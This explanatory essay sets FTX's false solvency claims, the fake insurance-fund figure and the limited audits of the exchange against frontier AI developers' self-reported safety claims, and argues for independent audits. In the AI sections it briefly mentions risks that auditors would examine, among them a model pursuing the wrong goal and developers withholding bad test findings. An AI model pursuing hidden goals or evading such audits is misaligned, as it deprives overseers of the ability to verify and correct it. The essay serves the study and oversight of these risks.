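# Self-Attestation and Independent Verification: FTX's Accounts and AI Developers' Safety Commitments

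## What is the difference between a company's own statement and an independent check?

Self-attestation is a company's claim about itself that no independent party has checked. Independent verification means that someone who does not answer to the company has examined the underlying evidence and confirmed the claim. Most business relies on both, and people tend to ask for verification when a false claim would harm them seriously and they could not detect it themselves.

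The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which failed in November 2022, vouched for its own solvency with figures that nobody independent had fully checked, although two accounting firms had audited parts of the group. The companies that build the most capable AI models now vouch for the safety of their products, and outside checks on those claims are only beginning to develop. FTX is a useful test case because investigators have examined its books and insiders have testified under oath, so we can ask whether a given kind of check would have worked.

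### FTX, Alameda and the AI developers

FTX was an online exchange where customers bought and sold cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, traded derivatives and borrowed money to trade. It opened in 2019, and by 2022 its customers were trading around $10–15 billion a day, according to *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the appeals court opinion in the criminal case against FTX's co-founder and chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX was once the second-largest exchange of its kind in the world (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them, and within days it filed for bankruptcy. The sentencing judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud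 and conspiracy in 2023, and he received a 25-year sentence. The appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026.

Alameda Research was a cryptocurrency hedge fund and trading firm that Bankman-Fried had run since 2017, two years before FTX opened. He stepped down as its chief executive in 2021 but still controlled both firms. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, which meant it stood ready to buy and sell so that other customers could always trade. In return, FTX gave it a large line of credit and let its account go below zero. Accountants call such a firm a related party, one so closely connected to a company that dealings between them need separate scrutiny. The run on FTX began when a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet.

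A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, and a company as a developer if it trains such a system from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. The paper recommends that auditors examine dangers such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks, a model pursuing the wrong goal, thieves copying the model, and users becoming addicted to it. Developers state publicly that they test for many such dangers and have safeguards against them, but much of the evidence stays inside the company, in training records, unpublished test results and models that only staff can use. FTX once held a stake in Anthropic. Anthropic announced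 that Bankman-Fried had led its Series B funding round, and FTX's shares went to new owners in the 2024 bankruptcy sale, as Grigera Naón reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (2026).

### Why outsiders discount a company's word

A company knows more about itself than outsiders do, and it gains from being believed. Its knowledge would make it an excellent witness if it had nothing to gain. Because it does, it may have a reason to mislead outsiders, who could easily catch a false claim only if they had the same information.

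Some of the information FTX kept private was in its software. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had built "special privileges" into the exchange's code that let Alameda withdraw unlimited funds. Customers could read Bankman-Fried's public assurances that their money was safe, but not the code.

An AI developer's private knowledge concerns how it tests its models and reports the results. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information the exact conditions of a safety test, whether its result applies to other situations, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. The company has a motive to do so because it decides whether a model is safe enough to release while racing competitors to release it. Its safety staff can also come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off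 early.

Without independent checks, being careful can also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. A careless developer can write "we test our models thoroughly before release" as easily as a careful one, but only the careful one pays for the tests, and buyers may be unable to tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues make this one of their main commercial arguments for audits.

A company's own statement still has some value. False statements can be crimes, and the threat of prison presumably keeps many executives honest. But Bankman-Fried was prosecuted and convicted only after FTX customers' money was gone.

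Making companies publish more helps up to a point, but some details should stay secret, such as exactly how a model might help someone build a chemical weapon, and many others mean little to a reader without expert training. According to Brundage and colleagues, company statements benefit from inside access but lack credibility, while third parties may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access to judge. A useful check needs somebody who has inside access and is free of conflicts of interest.

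The involvement of outside professionals does not meet that standard. Bankman-Fried wanted to tell the jury that lawyers had helped to structure loans from Alameda to him and other executives, but he conceded that he had never told them the money came from FTX's customers. The trial judge excluded the testimony, and Parker agreed that it risked lending the dealings "a misplaced air of legality". An examiner in the bankruptcy reported that one outside law firm, Fenwick & West, was "directly involved" in management's efforts to obscure FTX's closeness to Alameda from regulators and investors, according to ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management*. The firm stood by its work and replied that the examiner had made no finding of wrongdoing against it. On either account, the lawyers were working for FTX and had not been hired to tell depositors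 whether the money was there.

### Audit, review and a treacherous word

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. Brundage and colleagues distinguish it from evaluation, which means measuring or analysing a system whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. For example, an outside laboratory is evaluating a model when it measures how much the model helps with hacking, and verifying a claim when it checks the score the developer published.

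In an audit, a qualified outside party systematically examines evidence, then states a conclusion and the scope it covers. People often quote the conclusion without the scope. An auditor who has examined only one subsidiary's accounts has not vouched for the rest of the group.

American accounting standards define three kinds of engagement for claims other than ordinary financial statements. The Journal of Accountancy explains that in an examination the accountant gathers enough evidence for "reasonable assurance", while a review involves less work and gives only "limited assurance". In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out specified steps and reports the findings. *Chapter 7* of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards includes the same three kinds.

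The difference between an examination and a review shows in the wording of the accountant's report. *AT Section 101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, gives model texts for both. After an examination, the accountant writes that, in the firm's opinion, the client's figures are fairly presented. After a review, the accountant writes only that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest otherwise, and adds that a review is substantially smaller in scope. An accountant who has not looked very hard can truthfully write that nothing came to their attention. Outside accountancy, "review" has no fixed meaning and can cover anything from months with confidential records to a careful reading of a public document.

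A checker is independent if it has no financial, personal or contractual ties that could bias its conclusions. PCAOB starts from "independence in mental attitude", meaning that the accountant is honestly neutral and acts as neither advocate nor adversary. Because nobody can inspect an attitude, the profession has rules against situations in which an outsider would presume that the accountant had lost that neutrality. These rules cannot make anyone impartial, but an outsider can at least find out whether a checker has followed them.

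The word "attestation" has nearly opposite meanings in ordinary speech and in accounting. In ordinary speech, a company that attests to something is vouching for it, and "self-attestation" uses the word in this sense. Under the PCAOB's standard, an attest engagement is one in which an outside accountant reports on a matter for which another party is responsible. The company's own statement is called an "assertion", and the accountant must not take over the company's role in making it. So when a cryptocurrency firm advertises an "attestation" from its accountants, an outsider has done some work, though possibly quite limited work. An AI company that "attests" to its safety practices may only have signed a statement. The PCAOB warns in a footnote that state laws use the word in other senses again.

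### Five questions, tried on a bank balance

Labels such as "audited" or "independently tested" settle little by themselves. Five questions get further:

1. Which claim did the checker examine?
2. What evidence could the checker see?
3. Who chose and paid the checker?
4. Who received the result?
5. What followed from a bad one?

A company might tell its auditor that it has $40 million in the bank and hand over a printed statement. The statement may well be genuine, but it came through the one party with a reason to alter it. Under PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses which accounts to confirm, writes directly to the bank and receives the reply directly. (The current version covers financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, so it is later than FTX.) If the bank replies to the client by mistake, the auditor asks it to send the reply again. A form that leaves the amount blank for the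 bank to fill in may give better evidence than one that asks the bank to agree to a stated figure, though fewer recipients answer blank forms. The auditor can also look up the balance in the bank's system.

A bank can confirm in one letter that a certain account held a certain sum on a certain date, because that claim is narrow. The letter can't confirm a much larger claim such as "Our customers' money is safe". Wang testified that some of the money FTX's customers thought they had deposited with the exchange "went into Alameda's bank account instead". Alameda's bank could have confirmed the exact balance of that account, but the balance alone would not have shown whose money it was. The PCAOB closes part of this gap by telling auditors to consider also asking the bank about loans, credit lines and guarantees.

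The auditor's evidence is the bank's record, which the client cannot edit. That evidence is reliable only if the bank has no reason to mislead the auditor, and the standard requires auditors to consider what they know about the respondent's motives and objectivity. A letter from Alameda confirming what it owed FTX would have been very weak evidence, even in the correct form, because one man controlled both firms.

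The weakness of an independent check is that the client ordinarily chooses and pays the accountant. The procedure partly makes up for this, because even an accountant who badly wants to keep the client gets the number from a bank that has no stake in it. But the accountant still decides how hard to press when the number looks odd.

The bank sends its answer to the auditor. Outsiders see at most the auditor's opinion on the accounts as a whole, and if the company is private, they may not see even that.

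If the bank's figure differs from the client's, the auditor must determine whether the accounts are wrong, the company's internal controls have failed, or both. The PCAOB's sample attestation reports show how an accountant can disclose problems publicly. One gives a favourable opinion "except for" a named misstatement, and another declines to give any opinion because of restrictions on the accountant's work. A lender who reads either report can refuse the next loan. If no reader is able to act on the report, the auditor's discovery may have no consequences.

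### Where the comparison stops

FTX was proved in court to be a fraud. Evidence at trial showed that Bankman-Fried assured customers, investors and regulators that deposits were safe while moving billions of dollars of that money to Alameda and elsewhere and falsifying records to conceal it. He argued that Alameda's assets would have covered the debts in the end. Parker answered by citing *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision holding that someone who uses a material misstatement to trick a victim into handing over money commits fraud even if he doesn't want the victim to end up poorer.

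FTX's conduct does not imply that AI developers are dishonest, but a developer can believe its safety claims and still be wrong, because even the people who build these systems do not fully understand them. Brundage and colleagues list this limited understanding as a reason for outside checks, separate from bad incentives. They also cite the tendency of close-knit teams to talk themselves out of their doubts. They report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed.

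To catch a lie, a checker needs evidence that the company cannot tamper with, and the letter to the bank is a good model. Such evidence helps less with an honest mistake, because every record may be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. The checker then needs expertise and the freedom to run tests that the company did not think of. Brundage and colleagues include this distinction in their four proposed grades of AI audit. The highest grade would rule out material deception, but it was not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

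An outsider reading a confident safety claim usually cannot tell whether it is true, mistaken or dishonest. The five questions do not require anyone to guess which, just as an auditor asks the bank to confirm a client's balance whether or not the client is honest.

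## What did FTX say about its finances, and what was true?

FTX said that it kept customers' assets safe, that Alameda's account worked like anyone else's, that an insurance fund of a published size protected traders, and that outside accountants had audited its books. The first three claims were false, and the fourth was true of parts of the group. The false claims went unexposed for years because the evidence against them was in bank records, software and spreadsheets that customers never saw.

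### Where the customers' money went

Bankman-Fried told the public that FTX held customers' funds and did not "invest client assets", according to Wang's testimony, which Parker recounts. An exchange that keeps this promise can return all its customers' assets at once, unlike a bank, which openly lends out most of its deposits and can fail if too many depositors withdraw at the same time.

FTX did not have all the assets its customers had deposited. Cleary (2024), in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*, reviewed the earlier investigations for the bankruptcy court and described two ways the money left. FTX told customers to send dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent the money. Alameda could also draw directly on the exchange through privileges in the exchange's software. The money went to venture investments, property, political donations, share buybacks and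 repayments to Alameda's lenders.

Those repayments became urgent in 2022, when crypto prices crashed. Alameda's net asset value (what it owned minus what it owed) fell from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about a quarter of that by June 2022, and lenders recalled some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay lenders with FTX customers' money. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, testified that Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" to learn that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX.

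Ellison, Wang and Singh had all pleaded guilty and were testifying under cooperation agreements, which gave them a reason to please the prosecutors, but the case did not depend on their word. Christian Drappi, a former software engineer at Alameda, testified about a secretly recorded staff meeting in which Ellison said that the firm had used customer deposits to repay its loans and that Bankman-Fried had made the decision. FTX's general counsel, Can Sun, testified that Bankman-Fried had asked him to come up with legal justifications for the missing funds and was "not surprised at all" when Sun replied that the facts did not support any.

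### Alameda's account and the insurance fund

In 2019 Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's", which was far from true.

Suppose a customer puts up $1,000, borrows $4,000 and buys $5,000 of Bitcoin. If Bitcoin falls by 20%, the customer's own money is gone, and any further loss falls on the lender. FTX's software therefore monitored each account and sold the customer's holdings before that point, a process called automatic liquidation. Bankman-Fried promoted it to American regulators as a safety feature.

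FTX's software exempted Alameda from the limits it placed on ordinary traders. Alameda's account could stay below zero, and its credit line of about $65 billion, roughly one and a half times the whole firm's peak value, was too large to constrain it much. An ordinary trader who made a bad bet lost the collateral, but Alameda could carry on with other customers' money.

An exchange can have an innocent reason to give its main market maker special terms. If a glitch forces the market maker out, there may be nobody left to trade with, and some credit helps prevent that. FTX could have disclosed such an arrangement and let customers decide whether they liked it. Instead, Cleary reports that the trial evidence showed Bankman-Fried misrepresented Alameda's privileges to investors.

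Outsiders knew that the two firms were close. In September 2022, two months before the collapse, BNN Bloomberg (2022) compared the arrangement to the New York Stock Exchange and the trading giant Citadel Securities having the same owner, and quoted an analyst on the "inherent conflicts". Readers of the financial press could therefore learn of the conflict of interest, but not of the exemption or the credit line.

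The insurance fund was supposed to cover losses when automatic liquidation came too late. FTX published a figure for the fund's size, which changed from day to day. Wang testified that the figure was fake. The code multiplied the exchange's daily trading volume by a random number of around 7,500 and divided the result by a billion. On a day with $12 billion of trades, that gives about $90,000. The random number made the result look natural, and the trading volume made it rise and fall with the business, but the formula did not use the balance of any fund.

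FTX's claim about the fund's balance was perhaps the easiest of its false claims to check. Anyone who had asked to see the fund's account and compared its balance with the figure on the website would have found that they did not match.

### Seven versions for one lender

In June 2022 Genesis, a large crypto lender, asked Alameda for an up-to-date balance sheet. Ellison testified that an accurate one would have shown about $10 billion borrowed from FTX's customers and roughly $5 billion lent to Bankman-Fried and other insiders. She feared Genesis would recall its loans if it saw this, so she prepared seven alternative versions. She said Bankman-Fried chose the seventh, which Alameda sent to Genesis.

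Genesis had done what a careful lender does, up to a point. It asked the borrower for evidence, and the borrower made the evidence.

### The leaked balance sheet, line by line

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published figures from a private Alameda balance sheet dated 30 June. *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Blur* reported that Alameda had $14.6 billion of assets and $8 billion of liabilities, a difference of $6.6 billion. CoinDesk cautioned that the document might cover only part of Alameda. Cleary found that the figures generally correspond with a balance sheet that prosecutors later put before the jury.

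Alameda's largest asset was $3.66 billion of "unlocked FTT", and its third largest was $2.16 billion of "FTT collateral". FTT was a token that FTX had created in 2019, and "unlocked" means the holder was free to sell it. Together they come to $5.82 billion, or 40% of Alameda's listed assets. Without them, the assets fall to $8.78 billion and exceed liabilities by $0.78 billion.

It seems fair to remove FTT from the liabilities too, since they included $292 million of it. That leaves a cushion of just over $1 billion. Alameda also held similar tokens, SRM, MAPS and OXY, from projects that Bankman-Fried had helped to found, funded or advised. Cleary counts roughly $1 billion of them among the assets. CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Empire Was Crushed by This Infamous Balance Sheet* (2023) lists a further $320 million or slightly less of SRM posted as collateral, and $330 million of SRM among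 the liabilities. Removing all four tokens from both sides leaves almost no cushion.

| $ billion | As listed | Without FTT among the assets | Without FTT, SRM, MAPS and OXY on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 14.6 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| Liabilities | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Cushion | 6.6 | 0.8 | about 0 |

The $7.4 billion of liabilities in the last column is simply the loans that Alameda had to repay.

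The balance sheet also made Alameda's finances look better than they were. Ellison testified that Alameda owed FTX's customers about $10 billion that June, but the sheet listed only $8 billion in total liabilities. If she was right, whoever drew it up must have left out most of the debt or netted it against assets. CoinDesk's readers could not have known this, but the tokens alone were enough to alarm them.

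### Why a token cannot hold up the company that issued it

A company that creates 100 tokens, sells one for $10 and keeps the rest can say that it owns $990 worth of tokens, even though only $10 has changed hands. If it tried to sell the other 99, it would soon run out of people willing to pay $10.

Ellison testified that Alameda received 60–70% of the first FTT for free. By November 2022, FTX's website valued all the FTT in circulation at $5.1 billion, less than the $5.82 billion of FTT on Alameda's June balance sheet. The two figures don't contradict each other, because circulating supply leaves out some of the tokens that exist. Wang told the jury that there were not enough buyers to take all of Alameda's FTT at the going price.

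Bankman-Fried had understood for years how much Alameda relied on FTT. In September 2019 he wrote that Alameda's net asset value was "extremely dependent on exactly how you count FTT", and that without FTT the firm could not support its borrowing. That December he told a law firm that Alameda could not sell its FTT at market value "without crashing the market".

FTT did have some value. It gave holders a discount on trading fees, and FTX spent about a third of its trading commissions buying back and destroying tokens, which made the remaining ones scarcer. In 2021, Binance, a rival exchange and early investor in FTX, accepted nearly $555 million of FTT as part of the payment for its stake. According to Ellison, Alameda also bought FTT, sometimes at a loss, to stop the price from falling.

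But the discount has value only while people want to trade on FTX, and the buybacks depend on commissions from that trading, so both disappear if customers lose faith in the exchange and leave. A lender holding FTT as security for an Alameda loan would want to sell it if Alameda and FTX got into trouble, when nobody would want to buy it. FTT was therefore a poor cushion against FTX's failure, whereas gold or dollars would have kept their value.

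### From the leak to the bankruptcy

On 6 November, four days after the CoinDesk report, Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, announced that his company would sell all its remaining FTT. Ellison replied on Twitter that Alameda would happily buy all of it that day at $22 a token. The offer was probably a bluff. Nansen's *Blockchain Analysis*, which used the public record of crypto transactions, valued Binance's holding at $584 million and concluded that Alameda probably could not pay for it from its known wallets.

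Nansen had also found that Alameda transferred $4.1 billion of FTT to FTX in the weeks before the leak. Anyone can see transfers of this kind, but an outsider can't tell from them what the money was for or who owed what to whom afterwards.

The offer held the price at around $22 for a while. By then customers were withdrawing their money, about $6 billion in 72 hours by Bankman-Fried's estimate. On 7 November he tweeted, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." Wang testified that neither statement was true, because FTX did not have enough to cover customers' withdrawals. Bankman-Fried told the jury he had meant that Alameda was still worth about $10 billion more than it owed, and that he deleted the tweet when the market crashed and the surplus shrank to almost nothing. Even if he believed that, Alameda's surplus did not establish that FTX could return customers' coins, which was what they wanted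 to know.

FTX stopped crypto withdrawals on the afternoon of 8 November. FTT, which had traded at about $25 before the leak, was down to about $4. A fall of that size cuts the value of the FTT on Alameda's balance sheet by almost $5 billion. Bankman-Fried asked Binance for a rescue the same day, but the deal failed within a day. On 11 November he resigned as chief executive and FTX filed for bankruptcy.

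If FTX had kept its promise, it would have lost its customers and its future income in these nine days of withdrawals, but everyone would have got their money. People often describe the nine days as a bank run, but a run can bring down a sound bank because the bank has lent out its money.

### What John Ray found

John Ray, who replaced Bankman-Fried, had overseen the liquidation of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a 2001 accounting scandal. Six days into the job, he told the bankruptcy court that he had never in his career seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". FTX had no accurate list of its own bank accounts. Employees requested payments in an online chat, and managers approved them with emojis. Staff used an unsecured group email account to access the digital keys that controlled the company's crypto. Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting.

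Cleary notes that FTX also had no complete list of the people who worked for it, partly because some had resigned verbally or over the messaging app Signal. Senior staff often set their Signal messages to delete automatically, so many of the conversations in which they made decisions are lost. Some of the records that did exist were misleading. For example, investigators found a backdated agreement written to explain why Alameda had been holding cash for FTX's customers.

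Ray's first court filing included a balance sheet for Alameda and its affiliates as of 30 September 2022, but he warned that he had no confidence in it. Forkast reported that the unaudited sheet listed $13.46 billion in assets and about $5.1 billion in liabilities. On paper, Alameda's assets exceeded its liabilities by more than $8 billion six weeks before it went bankrupt. One of its two largest assets was more than $4 billion of loans to related parties, including $1 billion to Bankman-Fried. These loans had the same weakness as the FTT, because the firm was counting on repayment from people who would be ruined if it failed.

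Ray's later report on FTX's controls quotes Bankman-Fried privately calling Alameda "unauditable", meaning that its own staff could only roughly estimate its balances. He joked that they sometimes came across $50 million of assets they had lost track of. Even if everyone at FTX had been honest, the company could not have given an accurate account of its finances, because it didn't know what they were. An outside checker who asked for a list of bank accounts and got no reliable answer would have learned of this problem without having to catch anyone in a lie.

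### What the investors checked

FTX's investors included some of the world's best-known funds, and at its height they valued the company at $32 billion. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, invested $275 million and lost all of it. Temasek later said it had spent about eight months in 2021 checking the company. It said it had reviewed FTX's audited financial statements, which showed a profit, taken advice from outside specialists on law, regulation and cybersecurity, and interviewed employees, people in the industry and other investors.

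That is a lot of work, and it's hard to call it careless, but it mostly concerned whether FTX had the right licences and could keep hackers out. Asking other investors for their opinion can also be circular, since each may be reassured that the others have already invested.

Paradigm, an American fund that invested $278 million, came closer to the truth. Its co-founder Matt Huang testified that the firm had asked whether Alameda got preferential treatment on the exchange, and FTX said that it did not. This was the right question, but FTX had a reason to answer it falsely, and the exchange's code showed that Alameda did get preferential treatment. Huang also testified that FTX had no proper board of directors when Paradigm invested, so no group inside the company was responsible for asking the same question with more authority.

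The revenue figures that investors saw were unreliable too. Singh testified that Bankman-Fried had him falsify and backdate FTX's revenue.

Roberts (2022) noted in *FTX's balance sheet from hell* that the venture capital firm Sequoia had commissioned a flattering 14,000-word profile of Bankman-Fried, which it quietly took down when FTX failed. Someone considering FTX in early 2022 would have seen Sequoia's name and assumed that its experts had looked at the books, but outsiders had no way to find out what the experts had looked at.

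### Does repayment change the verdict?

Many of FTX's customers are getting their money back. The bankrupt estate has been paying creditors in instalments and announced the fifth, of about $900 million, in July 2026 (FTX, 2026). Bankman-Fried takes this as proof that FTX was always solvent, which he defined in 2025 as having more assets than liabilities. The newsletter writer Molly White says he invented this definition. Accountants do use a similar test, but they would not let a company value its assets at prices it could never get.

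Sam Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon in June 2026, the week he lost his appeal, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction and the order that he forfeit $11.02 billion. In his petition, he questions whether prosecutors should have been allowed to present evidence of customers' losses, and argues that the Constitution limits a fine that could leave him unable to support himself after prison. The government's response was due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

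The repayment plan also gives customers back less than it seems to, because it values their crypto at its price on the day of the bankruptcy. A Bitcoin cost less than $17,000 that day and more than $100,000 by December 2024. Even with the interest that the plan adds, a customer who had left one Bitcoin with FTX could buy back only about a fifth of one at the later price.

Part of the money for the repayments came from investments that rose in value after FTX failed, especially its stake in Anthropic. Nobody could have known in November 2022 that the stake would do so well, and the customers had never agreed to own part of an AI company. Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge, compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas, wins, and wants a lighter sentence for paying it back. Parker likewise dated the fraud to when the customers' money went to Alameda.

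FTX had said that it was holding its customers' assets. An accountant who counted them on 1 November 2022 would have found billions of dollars missing, regardless of any later rise in the price of Anthropic's shares.

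## Why did FTX's audits not reveal the missing money?

Two accounting firms audited FTX's exchanges, and both gave clean opinions, meaning they judged the accounts to be fair. Neither audited Alameda, where the customers' money had gone. The firm that audited the main exchange had papers in its files that pointed to Alameda, but the American markets regulator alleged that the firm's staff hardly looked into them.

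### Who audited what

In *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, Ray (2022) sorted Bankman-Fried's companies into four groups: FTX Trading, which ran the international exchange; FTX US, a smaller exchange for Americans; Alameda; and several companies that held venture investments. He found audit opinions only for the two exchanges. He knew of FTX US's auditor, Armanino, but was not familiar with FTX Trading's auditor, Prager Metis, and noted that its website advertised a headquarters in the metaverse.

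| Part of the group | Auditor | Periods audited |
|---|---|---|
| FTX Trading | Prager Metis | April–December 2019, 2020, 2021 |
| FTX US | Armanino | 2020, 2021 |
| Alameda | None found | None |
| Venture companies | None found | None |
| All four together | None found | None |

A third firm, Moore Stephens CPA, was hired to audit one Hong Kong company in the group. Cleary reports that lawyers for the bankrupt estate found the firm's work limited and saw nothing in it to worry about.

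The gaps in the table matter because of how loans appear in accounts. Suppose an exchange lends $40 of deposits to its owner's trading firm, which spends the money on a beach house. The exchange's accounts still show a $40 asset, because the trading firm owes it $40. If an accountant combines the two firms' accounts, the loan cancels out, since a business can't owe money to itself, and the combined accounts show a beach house in place of the deposits.

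Nobody seems to have prepared combined accounts for FTX and Alameda, and probably nobody could have. Ray's team found that 56 companies in the group had produced no financial statements, according to Kitco's *FTX's first interim report since bankruptcy reveals massive failures in management* (2023). Bankman-Fried himself thought Alameda could not be audited. An auditor who insisted on including Alameda would probably have had to give up, but investors would have learned a lot from that.

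The trade magazine Internal Auditor pointed out that neither firm gave an opinion on internal controls, the routines a company uses to prevent mistakes and theft, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. A year-end balance can be correct even when these controls are weak, so an auditor can conclude that the balance is right without vouching for the controls.

Armanino's chief operating officer relied on this distinction when critics blamed the firm. "We were never engaged to audit internal controls," he said, according to Business Insider's *FTX US's auditor stands by its accounting work* (2022). He added that the rules require such audits of public companies but not private ones like FTX US, and that Armanino had never worked for FTX's international business, according to CryptoSlate's *Armanino defends its past FTX.US audits*.

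He was right about the scope, but the estate's investigators also criticised the work Armanino did take on. Cleary, who identifies the firm only as the auditor of FTX US, reports that it rated the money owed to customers as high-risk but completed only one of the four tests it had planned for that figure, which was over $200 million. It checked some debts from related parties by asking Bankman-Fried to confirm them, without seeking records showing that the borrower could pay.

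The investigators partly blamed close relationships between the auditor's staff and FTX's. They were not neutral, because they were considering whether the estate could sue the auditor, but the number of completed tests is documented.

Armanino noticed the poor controls and drafted letters describing them as "Material Weaknesses". FTX US dismissed the firm in September 2022 after receiving the drafts. Such letters go to the client, so customers would not have seen them.

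### The SEC's cases against Prager Metis

By January 2021 FTX wanted audited accounts for a planned stock market listing and for private investors who were asking to see them, but it had failed to find a firm willing to do the audit. Then someone introduced Bankman-Fried to a partner at Prager Metis. The two companies first met within weeks, before Prager Metis had decided whether to accept FTX as a client.

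The *Complaint* (2024) filed against Prager Metis by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, alleges that other partners warned that the firm had too little experience with crypto exchanges and was in its busiest season. One wrote after the first meeting that billions of dollars in assets seemed to be missing from FTX's books, along with large dealings with related parties. The lead partner admitted that staffing would be "somewhat on the fly" but went ahead.

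The SEC alleged that he did not understand the business. He later explained that he had thought customers' dollars went "into the blockchain", but customers were sending them to a bank. A blockchain is a shared public record of crypto transactions and cannot hold dollar deposits.

Prager Metis issued clean reports in July 2021 and April 2022, stating each time that it had followed American auditing standards. After FTX collapsed, the firm's managers found that nobody had formally finalised either audit file. Some papers showed no sign that the lead partner had reviewed them. One, about the largest asset on FTX's 2020 balance sheet, contained text pasted from work for another client.

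The SEC charged Prager Metis with negligence-based fraud, alleging that the firm had wrongly claimed to follow auditing standards, not that it knew about the theft. In September 2024 the firm agreed, without admitting or denying the findings, to pay $745,000, have an independent consultant review its procedures, and accept limits on taking new audit clients (SEC, 2024).

The announcement also covered an older case about the firm's independence from its clients. The SEC (2023) had accused Prager Metis and its Californian affiliate of putting indemnification clauses in their contracts. Such a clause typically makes the client cover the auditor's losses if someone sues over the work, so the auditor has less to lose from doing the work badly.

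The SEC (2023) counted 62 audits, 11 examinations and 144 reviews under such contracts between December 2017 and October 2020, and the clients paid more than $3 million in fees. According to a later SEC order, the agency alleged that the firm had been on notice of the problem since January 2019. FTX signed its contract in February 2021, after the period in question, so this case does not show that Prager Metis lacked independence from FTX.

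Prager Metis and its affiliate agreed to pay $1 million in penalties in the independence case and to give up $205,000 in fees and interest. The two cases cost them $1.95 million in total, more of it for the clauses than for the FTX audits.

Prentice (2023) reported for Reuters that when the SEC brought the independence case, Prager Metis said it had always acted independently and that the allegations arose "solely from template indemnification language". The firm said it would defend itself vigorously, but it settled a year later.

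In April 2026 the SEC acted against the lead partner, Francis Decker, who accepted a two-year suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Hands FTX Auditor Two-Year Suspension Over ‘Negligent’ Work* (2026). The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative Proceedings* (2026) describes his conduct as negligent, and he too neither admitted nor denied the findings. Because of these settlements, no court has tested the SEC's account of the audits, but much of it rests on documents from the audit files, several of which the complaint reproduces.

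### Which audit steps would have found the gap?

An auditor normally confirms a client's assets with whoever holds them. FTX had given Prager Metis documents instructing customers to wire dollars to Alameda's bank accounts. According to the SEC, Prager Metis should then have asked whether Alameda held the accounts for the customers' benefit, whether it mixed their cash with its own, whether there was a custody agreement, and how anyone matched the bank balance to FTX's ledger. The audit plan did not cover these questions.

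A letter to Alameda's bank could have settled at least the first of them before the July 2021 report, fifteen months before FTX failed. The reply might not have revealed a shortfall, because if Alameda had plenty of cash that day, the balance could have looked healthy even though customers had no separate claim on it. But an auditor who found customers' money in a trading firm's ordinary bank account would have had good reason to investigate further.

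Auditors need a different procedure for crypto because when an exchange keeps its own coins, there is no bank to write to. The auditor can ask the exchange to sign a message with its wallet's secret key, then look up the wallet's balance on the blockchain. This shows that the exchange controls the coins, but not how many it should have.

The auditor should also have tested FTX's dealings with Alameda. FTX disclosed some of these in a questionnaire and supplied contracts that Bankman-Fried had signed on behalf of both companies. One was a payment agent agreement under which Alameda handled cash for FTX, and it may well have been the backdated agreement that investigators later found.

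For the first audit, Prager Metis recorded what it knew about Alameda's borrowing in a single line. The SEC alleged that the firm accepted without checking the claim that Alameda borrowed on the same terms as any small customer. It could have checked by comparing Alameda's account on the exchange with another customer's. An accountant might have missed the special permissions in the code, but should not have missed a huge negative balance.

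The audit firm had a better chance of finding the missing money in its second audit. During 2021, Alameda's debt to FTX grew from nothing to $1.2 billion, or about 44% of FTX's total assets. Account records available to the auditors showed large transfers in round numbers, including two of $400 million each to a bank account that Alameda controlled. The SEC says insiders used this account to misappropriate customers' money.

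Prager Metis reused the one-line paper from the year before and obtained a confirmation that $1.2 billion was the correct figure. Bankman-Fried, FTX's chief executive, signed the confirmation on Alameda's behalf, in effect confirming his own figure. He signed it on 2 April 2022, the day FTX issued its accounts.

Checking whether Alameda could repay its debt would not have been enough either, because in late 2021 Alameda was worth many times that debt on paper. The auditor would also have had to check how much of that wealth was FTT. Tracing the transfers would have been simpler. Cleary reports that the auditor had identified the separation of customers' assets as a significant fraud risk, and that the estate's investigators thought the unusual transactions would have revealed that FTX was not keeping those assets separate.

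The most direct way to find the missing money was to add up what FTX owed its customers and compare the total with what it held. FTX's accounts made this check easy to overlook because they left customers' crypto off the balance sheet. This can be reasonable when a company is only holding the crypto for its customers, just as a cloakroom does not count coats as its property or the duty to return them as a debt. But an auditor who accepts this treatment needs to check that the company still has the crypto.

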